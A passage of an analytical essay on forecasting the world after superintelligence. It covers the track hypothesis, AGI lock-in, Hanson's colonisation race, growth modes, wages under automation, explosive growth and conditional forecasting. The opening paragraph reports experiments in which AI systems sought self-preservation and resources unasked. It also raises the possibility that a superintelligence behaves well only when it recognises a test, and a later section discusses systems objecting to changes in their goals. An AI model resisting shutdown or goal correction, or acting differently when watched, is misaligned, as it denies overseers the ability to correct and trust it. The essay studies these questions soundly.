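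In these experiments, some AI systems took steps of the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, without anybody asking them to. We can't infer from them how often superintelligent agents would do the same. Small changes in the instructions changed the results enormously, and the models had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A superintelligence might not be imitating anything. It should also be better at noticing when survival or resources would help, so a weaker system's failure to seek them is only slight evidence that a stronger one won't. And it might behave well in tests because it recognises them. The experiments are most useful as evidence that developers in 2025 could not reliably give a system exactly the goals they intended.

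### The track hypothesis

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Bostrom suggested that if designers learn to control an agent's goals, the world after the transition might be easier to forecast than our own. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence those minds' values. With advanced technology, the minds could then make the world conform to their values. So perhaps we only have to work out what the later world's creators will value to predict what it will be like.

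Bostrom thought there might be fairly few plausible ruling values. Each defines an end state, in which the rulers have arranged all the matter they control to contain as much as possible of what they value. He called this the track hypothesis, because once events are on a track, they continue to the end state for that value. A superintelligence could in principle want to turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build one that did.

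Similarly, we may be unable to predict how a marble dropped into a bowl will roll and bounce, but we know that it will come to rest at the bottom. If the track hypothesis is true, the millionth year after the transition could be easier to forecast than the tenth, when the new rulers might still be gathering materials and dealing with accidents. In our world, by contrast, billions of people with different aims keep interfering with one another's plans.

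A forecaster doesn't have to know which track the world will take. She might give a credence of 0.5 to rulers who want as much pleasure as possible, 0.3 to rulers who want as many living people as possible, and 0.2 to rulers who want as many park benches as possible. She expects all three to gather most of the matter they can reach, so she can be confident in that prediction whichever rulers win. She is less certain that there will still be people. If she puts the probability of that at 0.4 on the pleasure track, 1 on the population track and 0 on the park bench track, her overall credence is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.5.

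### Institutions that never change

The track hypothesis requires the ruling value to last long enough to shape the world. No human government has lasted anywhere near a million years. Rulers die and their successors want different things, officials disobey, and later generations reinterpret the founders' words.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can, could remove these causes of change. Digital minds need not age, and their operators can store exact copies of them. If somebody disputes what a rule means, an institution can restart a copy of a mind that understood the founders' intentions and ask it. It can also have its AI officials check one another's work. They concluded that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a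 detailed statement of almost any set of values, and to run institutions that competently pursue those values, for millions or perhaps trillions of years. They claimed only that such a lock-in would be feasible, and it might still require most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set it up.

The claim about preserving information is easy to believe. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its charter in distant places, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being damaged in any year. Every December, it uses a mathematical check to identify intact copies and replaces the damaged ones with them. It loses the text only if all ten copies are damaged in the same year, which has a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a billion years, the chance of losing it is about one in 100 billion. However, the risks may not be independent, because a war or a coup could destroy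 or rewrite every copy at once.

It is harder to be sure that the institution will keep obeying its charter. If its goals have a 1 per cent chance of changing in some important way each century, they have practically no chance of lasting a million years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, they would have to change less often than about once in 9.5 million years on average. Nobody has evidence about rates that low, so a forecast of lock-in has to rest on an argument about how the institution works.

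Part of that argument is Bostrom's claim that agents have a reason to keep their final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality requires this. An agent is irrational in the relevant way only if it neglects the means to a goal it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting anything. If the paper is right, a superintelligence could drop its goals without making a mistake. One reply in the online discussion of the paper is that developers may well build AI systems that judge all future outcomes by their present values, because humans roughly do the same. Such a system would object to a change of goals, whether or not rationality requires it to. The forecast of stable goals would then depend on how people design the system.

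### When a known goal is not enough

Bostrom himself pointed out that we could know what a superintelligence values and still know little about the world it would produce. For example, nobody knows which physical structures produce the most pleasure, so even if we knew that a superintelligence wanted to maximise pleasure, we would still have to work out what it would build.

Small differences in the wording of a goal can lead to very different worlds. A ruler that wants people to be happy might be able to support either a trillion people with a happiness of 1 each or a million with a happiness of 100 each. It will choose the trillion if it wants the highest total, since their total is 10,000 times as large, but the million if it wants the highest average. A forecaster who knows only that the ruler "values happiness" can't tell which world to expect.

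Lock-in makes a world predictable only in the respects that the ruling goals fix, and some goals are meant to keep the future open. If the founders of a lasting institution told it to protect free elections and otherwise leave people alone, we could predict that elections would be held but not who would win them or what the winners would do.

The track hypothesis also works best if one agent, or one group with a common aim, has control. In 1998 Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent powers. In his 2012 paper, he acknowledged that other superintelligences would complicate even the convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understood. Two rulers with different goals might divide the galaxy between them, agree on a compromise that neither would have chosen alone, or spend most of their resources on weapons, and we might not be able to predict which even if we knew their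 goals exactly.

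## Forecasts from competition and economic growth

Forecasting can be easier with thousands or millions of competitors than with two rulers, because we can ask which behaviour will spread and which will die out, whatever any one competitor wants. Similarly, economists can predict that bread will sell for roughly what it costs to bake and deliver, without knowing anything about individual bakers.

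### The race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson used this kind of reasoning to forecast how an advanced civilisation would spread through space. Suppose suitable stars are 10 light years apart and all ships travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Patient colonists stay at each star for 80 years before launching new ships, so they advance 10 light years every 100 years. Hasty colonists stay only 20 years, so they advance 10 light years every 40 years. After a thousand years, the patient colonists have travelled 100 light years and the hasty ones 250. If whoever reaches a star first keeps it, the descendants of the hasty colonists will hold the whole frontier, even if only one of the first thousand colonies was hasty.

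Colonists who leave too early will die out. Suppose a colony can build 1,000 probes, and one probe in 100 survives the journey. The colony will found ten others. If its colonists left much earlier, with 100 probes, they would still found one. Colonies that do this overtake those that wait, until the colonies in front can't send colonists any sooner without dying out. Let *x* be the distance from one colony to the next, *T* the time between their foundings, and *G* the average number of new colonies that each one founds. The colonists at the frontier will be those with the highest speed, *x*/*T*, that keeps *G* at 1 or more. Hanson concluded that at the leading edge, on average only one probe from each colony will survive to found another.

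The model also implies that colonists should be willing to use far more resources to make each probe sturdier. Suppose that dust destroys probes at a constant rate per light year, and that one in a trillion arrives. Halving that rate would raise the chance of arriving to its square root, one in a million. On average, as many probes would then arrive from a million sturdier ones as from a trillion of the original design.

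Colonists who devote everything to speed leave many resources unused, so Hanson thought a lone inhabited system like ours could survive, surrounded by those resources, within a large colonised region. Someone who expects superintelligences to gather nearly all the matter they can reach would forecast the opposite.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, used selection to reach a quite different conclusion. They argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, so those that last long enough to colonise the galaxy are the least likely to do it aggressively. Both arguments could be right, because war might eliminate the most aggressive civilisations before they leave home, and the race might then favour the fastest of the rest. The reliability of a forecast based on selection therefore depends on how well we know what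 eliminates the losers.

### Clemmensen's objection

Hanson stated that his argument needs four conditions: colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, nobody can enforce property rights over stars that no one has reached, and the race lasts long enough for the fastest to pull ahead.

Hanson had assumed that there would be more than one superintelligence and that they would want to expand. Dan Clemmensen, replying to him on the Extropians list on 20 July 1998, called these "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about a superintelligence's structure and motives. He suggested that a superintelligence might accept Hanson's reasoning, examine its own mind and infer that all superintelligences will want to merge. Hanson had also claimed that banking experts already know things that would help forecast banking after a singularity. Clemmensen guessed that a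 single superintelligence would have no use for banks.

The objection about motives is the weaker one, because a selection argument works even if most agents don't want to expand. If 999 superintelligences stay at home and one sends out probes, that one will populate the frontier. Clemmensen's example avoids this only because every superintelligence in it wants to merge, and he gave no reason to expect that.

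The objection about the number of competitors is more serious, because selection needs at least two. In March 1998, Hanson accepted that any effective property rights would slow colonisation, although the resources needed to catch a colonist who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with the colonist's lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of strategies among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His forecast that the frontier will move as fast as possible therefore assumes weak coordination.

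### A series of growth modes

Another kind of forecast is based only on world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than on the behavior of individual agents. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into a few periods, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate. The table gives the version Hanson preferred in his 2000 revision. Its first row describes the brain size of the largest-brained animals, which he used as a stand-in for growth before there was an economy.

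| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If another growth mode follows and is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson called the result a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

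Three cases are too few to justify that precision. Hanson assumed the factors are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Even if they are, a fourth draw has only a 50 per cent chance of landing between the smallest and the largest of the first three, because each of the four is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. If we leave out the comparison between brains and economies, only two factors remain, and the chance that the next one lands between them is one in three.

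The estimate also depends on how we count the modes. When Hanson added four modes together instead, he got an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. The next doubling time could then be anything from about three weeks to four years. This version fits the data nearly as well as the one in the table, and it did better in a test that used only data up to 1900. It predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, while the version in the table predicted 22-fold growth. The actual increase was 37-fold.

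Dates are even less certain. On 1 June 1998, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson used a model of investment supply and demand to put the change about a century and a half away. Four days later, in an email titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson suggested that it might come within about 50 years. In the version in the table, growth should also have been speeding up around 2020, as the industrial mode took over completely. But world product took 19 years to double after 2000, longer than the roughly 15 years Hanson had reported.

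Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single accelerating curve with random shocks to 12,000 years of data. In his model, the growth rate rises with output raised to a power *B*, so growth accelerates if *B* is above zero. He estimated *B* at 0.55, which implies that output becomes infinite at a finite date, with a median year of 2047. The model gives a probability of only about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens, but like von Foerster's margin of error, that figure leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. Roodman suggests the result might be a sign of great instability, which could mean much faster growth or a collapse. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find instead that productivity tends to rise by similar amounts each year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

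The rate of economic growth has changed by a factor of a hundred or more at least twice, which is a reason not to be certain that it will stay near its present level. This record is much weaker evidence for any particular figure for the next doubling time.

### What a machine does to a wage

Competition also lets us forecast pay. Suppose employers pay people 10 dollars an hour for a task, and a machine becomes available that does it equally well for 2 dollars an hour. An employer who switches saves 8 dollars an hour and can undercut rivals who don't. If employers can get as many machines as they want at that price, the human wage for the task can't stay much above 2 dollars for long. This holds whatever goes on inside the machine, as long as customers don't care who does the work and no law protects the workers. Customers sometimes do care, as in sport, where people want to watch human effort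 (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian 2025, *Discussion*).

The 2 dollars is the hourly price of using the machine, and this price depends on what else the machine could be doing. If the task takes 100 units of computing an hour at 2 cents a unit, the machine costs 2 dollars an hour. If demand from other industries raises the price of computing to 10 cents a unit, the cap on the human wage rises to 10 dollars an hour.

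*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this idea to a whole economy in which AGI can do every kind of work, given enough computing. Each person then earns at most the value of the computing needed to replace her. The paper cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that civilisation's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people could together perform up to 10²⁸ operations a second, so their wages would total at most about 10⁻²⁶ of all income.

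Workers can earn more than they do now from a much smaller share of income if total income grows enough. Suppose output is 100 today and workers receive 60 per cent of it. If output rises to 10,000 and their share falls to 3 per cent, they receive 300, five times as much as today. If their share falls to 0.3 per cent, they receive 30, half as much as today. In Trammell and Korinek's review, the fall in labour's share is a robust result of fully automating production, but wages may rise or fall.

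### When wages as a whole rise or fall

Restrepo argues that total wages will not fall below their level in an economy without AGI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced goods in the old way. They could earn their old wages there if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs and a smaller economy is just as productive per person. In a competitive economy, they must earn at least that much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them into it would raise total output.

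The argument applies to workers as a group, so some of them may still lose. It also fails if the AGI economy can outbid the zone for land, energy or minerals it needs. Restrepo thinks AGI would help expand the supply of these resources, and that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and these resources would still rise. But a worker who owns no land might not benefit. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They also warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth.

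In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast, Hanson described a world where wages do fall because the workers are "ems", detailed computer emulations of human brains. If an em can earn 5 dollars an hour and costs 2 dollars an hour to run, somebody can make 3 dollars an hour by copying it. Hanson expected people to keep making copies until the extra workers pushed the wage down to about 2 dollars, leaving most ems earning little more than the cost of running them. Ordinary humans would lose nearly all their jobs and live on investments in the em economy, if they had any. The forecast depends on copying being cheap and nobody restricting it. Restrepo's zone would help the humans only if the ems didn't outbid them for land and energy.

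In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh argue that wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. They rank tasks by complexity. Wages may rise forever if humans always have more complex work to do and automation is slow enough. They collapse if machines can perform even the most complex tasks that humans can. Wages can also fall before then if automation displaces workers faster than new capital creates jobs for them.

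Until machines can do everything, AI's effect on workers' income depends largely on the elasticity of substitution between people and AI, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income if this elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above a second, higher threshold. Between 1 and that threshold, workers receive a smaller share of income but earn more. Some evidence suggests that this has already happened. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

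Labour's share of income might not vanish, even in the long run. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers essential physical tasks, such as handling objects, that might need enormous amounts of computing to automate. If computing power stops growing before machines can take over those tasks, people will keep doing them and labour will keep a positive share.

### Explosive growth and diminishing returns

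Most forecasts of explosive growth rely on a feedback loop like the one in Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose AI researchers need a year to double their own ability and can then do research twice as fast. Suppose also each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before, because the researchers make the easy improvements first. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last.

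In this example, growth accelerates only if *k* is below 2. If *k* is 1.5, the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on. If *k* is 2, every doubling takes a year. If *k* is 3, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better.

A real economy has more than one such loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes loops in which discoveries in one field help research in others and extra output pays for more research. In its model, growth explodes if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere produces a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective probabilities that each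 loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for making more chips.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that diminishing returns will probably prevent runaway growth. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping the number of transistors on a computer chip doubling about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But there were about 20 doublings in that time, so each needed only about 1.15 times as much research as the one before, a *k* well below 2. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found much steeper diminishing returns, with each doubling of productivity needing roughly eight times as much research as the last.

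Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger for the whole economy than for chips. It still isn't decisive, because the threshold of 2 applies when research speeds up only as fast as technology improves. If growing output also pays for more machines to do research, the threshold is higher. Roodman similarly argues that growth can accelerate even while the returns to research fall.

Thorstad also doubts that doubling a machine's computing power doubles its intelligence. A chess program, for instance, gains a roughly fixed number of rating points each time its computer doubles in speed. Progress is slow when measured in points, but under the Elo formula each of these gains multiplies the odds in the program's favour by the same factor. Whether returns are diminishing therefore depends on how we measure ability, and nobody has a measure that shows how much faster a smarter machine would do research.

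### Bottlenecks

A feedback loop can also stall at a task that machines can't do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but humans still have to decide which matrix to invert.

The important parameter here is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ. If σ is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and unlimited left shoes are no use without more right ones. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough for unlimited output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, assume that it is below 1. Suppose that machines begin to do, without limit and for nothing, the tasks that now account for a share *s* of all costs. In a standard model with σ below 1, and with everything else unchanged, output is multiplied by

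(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.5 | Output multiplied by, if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 million |

If σ is 0.5, free and unlimited machine labour in half the economy only doubles output. This is why Jones expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. But the table also shows that a modest change in σ can greatly change a forecast, and nobody can yet measure σ for an economy run by AGI.

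According to the critical essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's figures show output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable only after 2100. Jones and Tonetti marked their March 2026 draft as preliminary. Davidson and colleagues reply in effect that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads from task to task quickly enough. The two teams could agree about σ and still disagree about how fast automation will spread.

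Research may have its own bottleneck, because a million new researchers help only if they can divide up the work and combine their results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models put no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. With a realistic limit, automating research would still probably lead to an explosion, but the usual evidence for one is less convincing.

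Restrepo's model has no explosion for a different reason. The amount of computing grows at a fixed rate *g*, and if AGI also does the science, output grows at

*g*(1 + 1/β),

where β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If *g* is 20 per cent a year and β is 1, output grows by 40 per cent a year. This is extremely fast, but the rate stays constant because Restrepo assumes that extra output doesn't make computing grow any faster. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to include the production of computing in such models. They also doubt that computing will keep growing as it has, which could mean slower growth than Restrepo forecasts.

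### Many competitors or one ruler

A single power that controlled the world could make most of these forecasts wrong. It could limit the copying of ems to keep their wages at 5 dollars an hour. It could also tax the owners of computers to support everybody else, stop growth at a level it liked, or forbid anyone to leave the solar system. Competitors can't safely do these things alone, because a firm that pays its ems 5 dollars an hour loses business to one that pays 2, and a colony that settles at one star falls behind those that keep expanding.

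The two conditions lead to some of the same forecasts. A ruler who wants as many happy people as possible would probably expand into space too, but without rivals would have no reason to waste resources on being first.

Suppose that a forecaster gives a credence of 0.8 to colonisation at the highest sustainable speed if many powers compete, and 0.1 if one power rules. If she thinks these are the only two possibilities and equally likely, her overall credence is 0.45. It rises to 0.73 if she becomes 90 per cent confident of competition, and falls to 0.17 if she becomes 90 per cent confident of a single ruler. Learning more about politics around the time of the transition would change her forecast more than learning more about engines.

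A ruler who wanted to prevent the race would also have to act early, before any colonists had a lead. The ruler could keep everyone at home, or send out only colonists whose goals would never change, which would require lock-in at every colony. If one colony's goals changed and nobody nearby could stop it, that colony could start the race.

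## How conditional forecasts are built and how long-range forecasts have fared

Hanson's forecast of a race across interstellar space holds only if many powers compete, and most of the other forecasts from physics, goals and economics are also conditional. To use one, a forecaster has to state the condition, judge how likely it is, and then judge how likely the outcome is given that condition.

The condition should be checkable. "If there is a singularity" is a poor condition because two people could agree about everything that had happened and still disagree about whether it was a singularity. "If by 2040 machines can do any office job for less than the worker's wage" is better. Suppose a forecaster gives this condition a credence of 0.3. Assuming it is met, she gives a credence of 0.6 to most adults having no paid job ten years later. Her credence that both will happen is 0.3 × 0.6, or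 0.18.

She has to judge the third step, that governments will ever pay most adults an income, on the assumption that the first two have happened. She might give it a probability of 0.1 overall, but 0.5 if most adults had no job. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.18, the probability of the first two steps, gives 0.09 for all three. If she used 0.1 by mistake, her answer would be a fifth of the correct figure.

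### Nielsen's chain

Some years after his exchange with Vinge, Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, used this method to ask how likely a singularity is. He split it into three events:

- A: within 100 years, people build computers at least as intelligent as humans.
- B: those computers quickly and repeatedly improve themselves until they far surpass us.
- C: this transforms the world until it is "utterly unrecognizable".

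If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Nielsen proposed two ranges of values for each step instead of arguing for exact ones. One was wide enough, he thought, to cover every reasonable person's view, and the other was narrower, for people with moderate views.

| Step | Any reasonable person | A moderate person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
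| B given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.012 to 0.51 |

Nielsen kept the ranges away from 0 and 1 because people are usually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. He thought that anyone who gave A a probability of 0.01 was claiming to understand human thought better than anybody yet does, and that anyone who gave it 0.99 was ignoring unknown obstacles and the chance that civilisation will suffer a major setback this century. He concluded that even a determined sceptic should allow about one chance in 500, which is too high to dismiss.

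One reader complained that the continents would stay recognisable for a long time, and Nielsen agreed that his description of C was too vague. Another said he could have added a step between B and C, in which the new machines care about the physical world and don't withdraw into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that this would change nothing, because if C requires the extra step, P(C given B) is the product of the probabilities of the two smaller steps.

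Nielsen is right about the mathematics, but the reader had noticed a real problem with how people choose the numbers. If we give each of the two smaller steps a range of 0.2 to 0.9 because we are unsure about it, their product ranges from 0.04 to 0.81, so the low end of Nielsen's range for P(C given B) drops from 0.2 to 0.04. We could make the singularity look as unlikely as we liked by describing it in more steps. A forecaster can guard against this by also estimating P(C given B) directly. If the two answers disagree, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

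The chain also counts only one way to reach C, so it gives a minimum for C's probability. Another reader pointed out that software minds might transform the world without being smarter than people, because their owners could copy them quickly and run them fast. Suppose P(B) is 0.3 and P(C given B) is 0.8, so the chain gives 0.24. If C has a 0.2 chance when B doesn't happen, we add 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, which brings the total to 0.38.

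### The cost of detail

If a story has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. With ten such steps, the probability is 0.11. This follows from the rule that A and B together are never more likely than A alone. Readers of a good scenario easily forget this, because each step seems likely when they come to it.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher pointed out that the more detailed a prediction is, the less secure it is. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that a post-transition economy would take between a week and twenty years to double. She might be only 40 per cent sure that it would take between one and five years, and 3 per cent sure that it would take between 24 and 26 months. She could be as confident as she likes if she made the range wide enough.

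*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, a forum essay, argues that long-range forecasts depend on so many conditional steps that they are more like opinion polls than predictions. This is a fair criticism of a scenario that follows one path, but a coarse forecast adds up the probabilities of many paths. Someone can forecast expansion into space without knowing which company will build the first superintelligence, or when, if most of the possible answers would lead to expansion.

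### "B given A" is not "A causes B"

We can forecast B given A without claiming that A would cause B. If we see people in the street with open umbrellas, it is probably raining, but opening umbrellas doesn't make it rain.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to steer the transition. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that the speed of the transition doesn't affect whether humans stay in control.

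| | Chance of a slow transition | Chance that humans stay in control |
|---|---|---|
| Careful world | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Careless world | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the transition turns out to be slow, the world is probably a careful one (with probability 0.8), and the chance that humans stay in control is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. If it turns out to be fast, the chance is 0.42. Both forecasts are correct, but a government that slowed the transition by force would not improve the chance, which would be 0.6 either way. To advise that government, a forecaster needs to know what causes what, and she can't learn this from the conditional probabilities alone.

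### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Judging a forecaster requires a long series of forecasts, because even a good forecaster will be wrong about a fifth of the time when she gives events a probability of 0.8.

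A forecast of B given A is void if A never happens, like a bet on a horse that doesn't run. Someone who thinks a singularity has a 10 per cent chance of happening this century must also think there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will be able to score her forecasts about its results by the end of the century. If a singularity does happen, it will probably happen only once, so there will be no series of cases on which to test such forecasts.

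There may also be no humans left to score the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction a probability of 0.3 if there is a singularity, and another gives it zero. If humans survive, the first scores 0.09 and the second gets a perfect 0. If they don't, no human will calculate the scores. So whenever people compare the two records, the forecaster who said zero will have the better score, even if 0.3 was the right probability.

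Even ordinary long-range forecasts can be hard to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that forecasters often worded them imprecisely, and that the data needed to judge them may be secret, lost or no longer collected. One of its better examples is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was 2 or 3 per cent too high. If the new minds don't use money, a forecast that the post-transition economy will double every month would be harder to check.

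### Three partial remedies

We can look for early indicators, events that would probably happen before the transition if a particular scenario were coming. Suppose a forecaster gives a scenario a credence of 0.2, and an indicator is three times as likely if the scenario is coming as if it isn't. Seeing the indicator raises her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, and so her credence to 0.43. She has to choose the indicator and the ratio beforehand, because almost any event can look like a sign afterwards. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, suggest that rival schools of thought should agree in advance how far each possible result ought to change their minds, and stake their reputations on keeping to that agreement.

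Conditional forecasts can also cover short periods after the condition is met. *Future progress in artificial intelligence (2025)* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked AI researchers to suppose that machines had reached roughly human ability, and then to say how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterwards. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. If the condition is ever met, people will be able to score the two-year forecast within two years. The thirty-year answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Their median was 90 per cent among people at conferences on general AI but 50 per cent among the most cited AI researchers.

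A third remedy is to score forecasters against one another. Two separate groups estimate the same probability, and each member also predicts the other group's median, with the closest prediction scoring best. Nobody has to wait for the event, so the method works even for questions about extinction. The hope is that forecasters will find it easiest to predict careful people's conclusions by thinking carefully themselves. But the method rewards agreement, so forecasters will score well even if both groups make the same mistake.

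### Vinge's symptoms in 2026

In his 1998 replies, Vinge named some early indicators meant to distinguish an approaching singularity from a scenario in which it never comes because software disappoints. In that scenario, the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold improvement in computers adds the same small amount, and very large software projects keep collapsing. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and said he wasn't claiming it was true.

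The symptom Vinge found most striking was a change in how people build large systems. If engineers kept to deterministic methods, he would bet on Murphy's law. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological ones, he thought a singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years, between 2008 and 2013, the most powerful systems might be best described as animals. This prediction has largely come true, though later than he suggested. Developers now train the most capable AI systems on examples rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described a network that has "reflexes" early in training and acquires "drives" later. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) remarks that this was already true when the scenario was written.

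Vinge also expected the most effective research organisations to stop suffering from crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was helping a great deal with coding but less with other parts of AI research. The median estimate among technical staff at Anthropic, an AI company, was that AI doubled their coding output. But in a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, software developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025. Both results could be right, because the trial used older tools and the Anthropic staff were only reporting their impressions. By the summer, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), there was a flurry of news about AI proving dozens of esoteric theorems.

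The third symptom was lasting technological unemployment, by which Vinge meant a loss of work, not a shift of jobs to new industries. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) gives the American unemployment rate for 2025 as 4 per cent, so this symptom had not appeared in the economy as a whole. But a national average can hide losses among, say, young programmers, and it takes years to tell whether unemployment is lasting.

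One symptom is therefore present, one is partly present, and one is missing at the national level. The symptom that is present may be weaker evidence than Vinge thought, because engineers would have adopted trained networks as soon as they worked well, whether or not the networks would keep improving. The symptoms also bear only on whether a singularity is coming, so someone fully convinced by all three would raise her credence in A but learn almost nothing about B given A.

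### Borders and bombs, 25 years ahead

Evidence about that second kind of judgement has to come from older forecasts on other subjects. The best-designed test began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions and added some about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

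Tetlock and colleagues left out questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would acquire nuclear weapons, and questions that were too hard, such as who would be the American president 25 years later. They counted people as experts if they had made a career of studying the subject or had written about it.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
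| Average Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, others | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, experts | 23% | 24% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, others | 45% | 27% |

On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly did better than the others. They also beat a rule that assigned every country the actual frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, everyone beat that rule, but expertise made no difference, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year as they did on nuclear weapons.

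Many of the forecasters also failed to raise their probabilities enough for longer periods. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in each five-year period, it has a 41 per cent chance of happening at least once in 25 years, but people tended to give lower estimates.

These results refute the view that nobody can forecast politics 25 years ahead, but they are less impressive than they sound. The samples were small, and most countries didn't change, so anyone who answered "no" to every nuclear question would have been right about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

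The questions about nuclear war show why it matters that the period was quiet. In 1997, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 11 per cent to somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18 per cent. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If somebody had, the experts would have scored worse with the same knowledge and reasoning. People who expect quiet score well in quiet times, but their success may not carry over to the transition, which is expected to be turbulent.

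### A list from 1967

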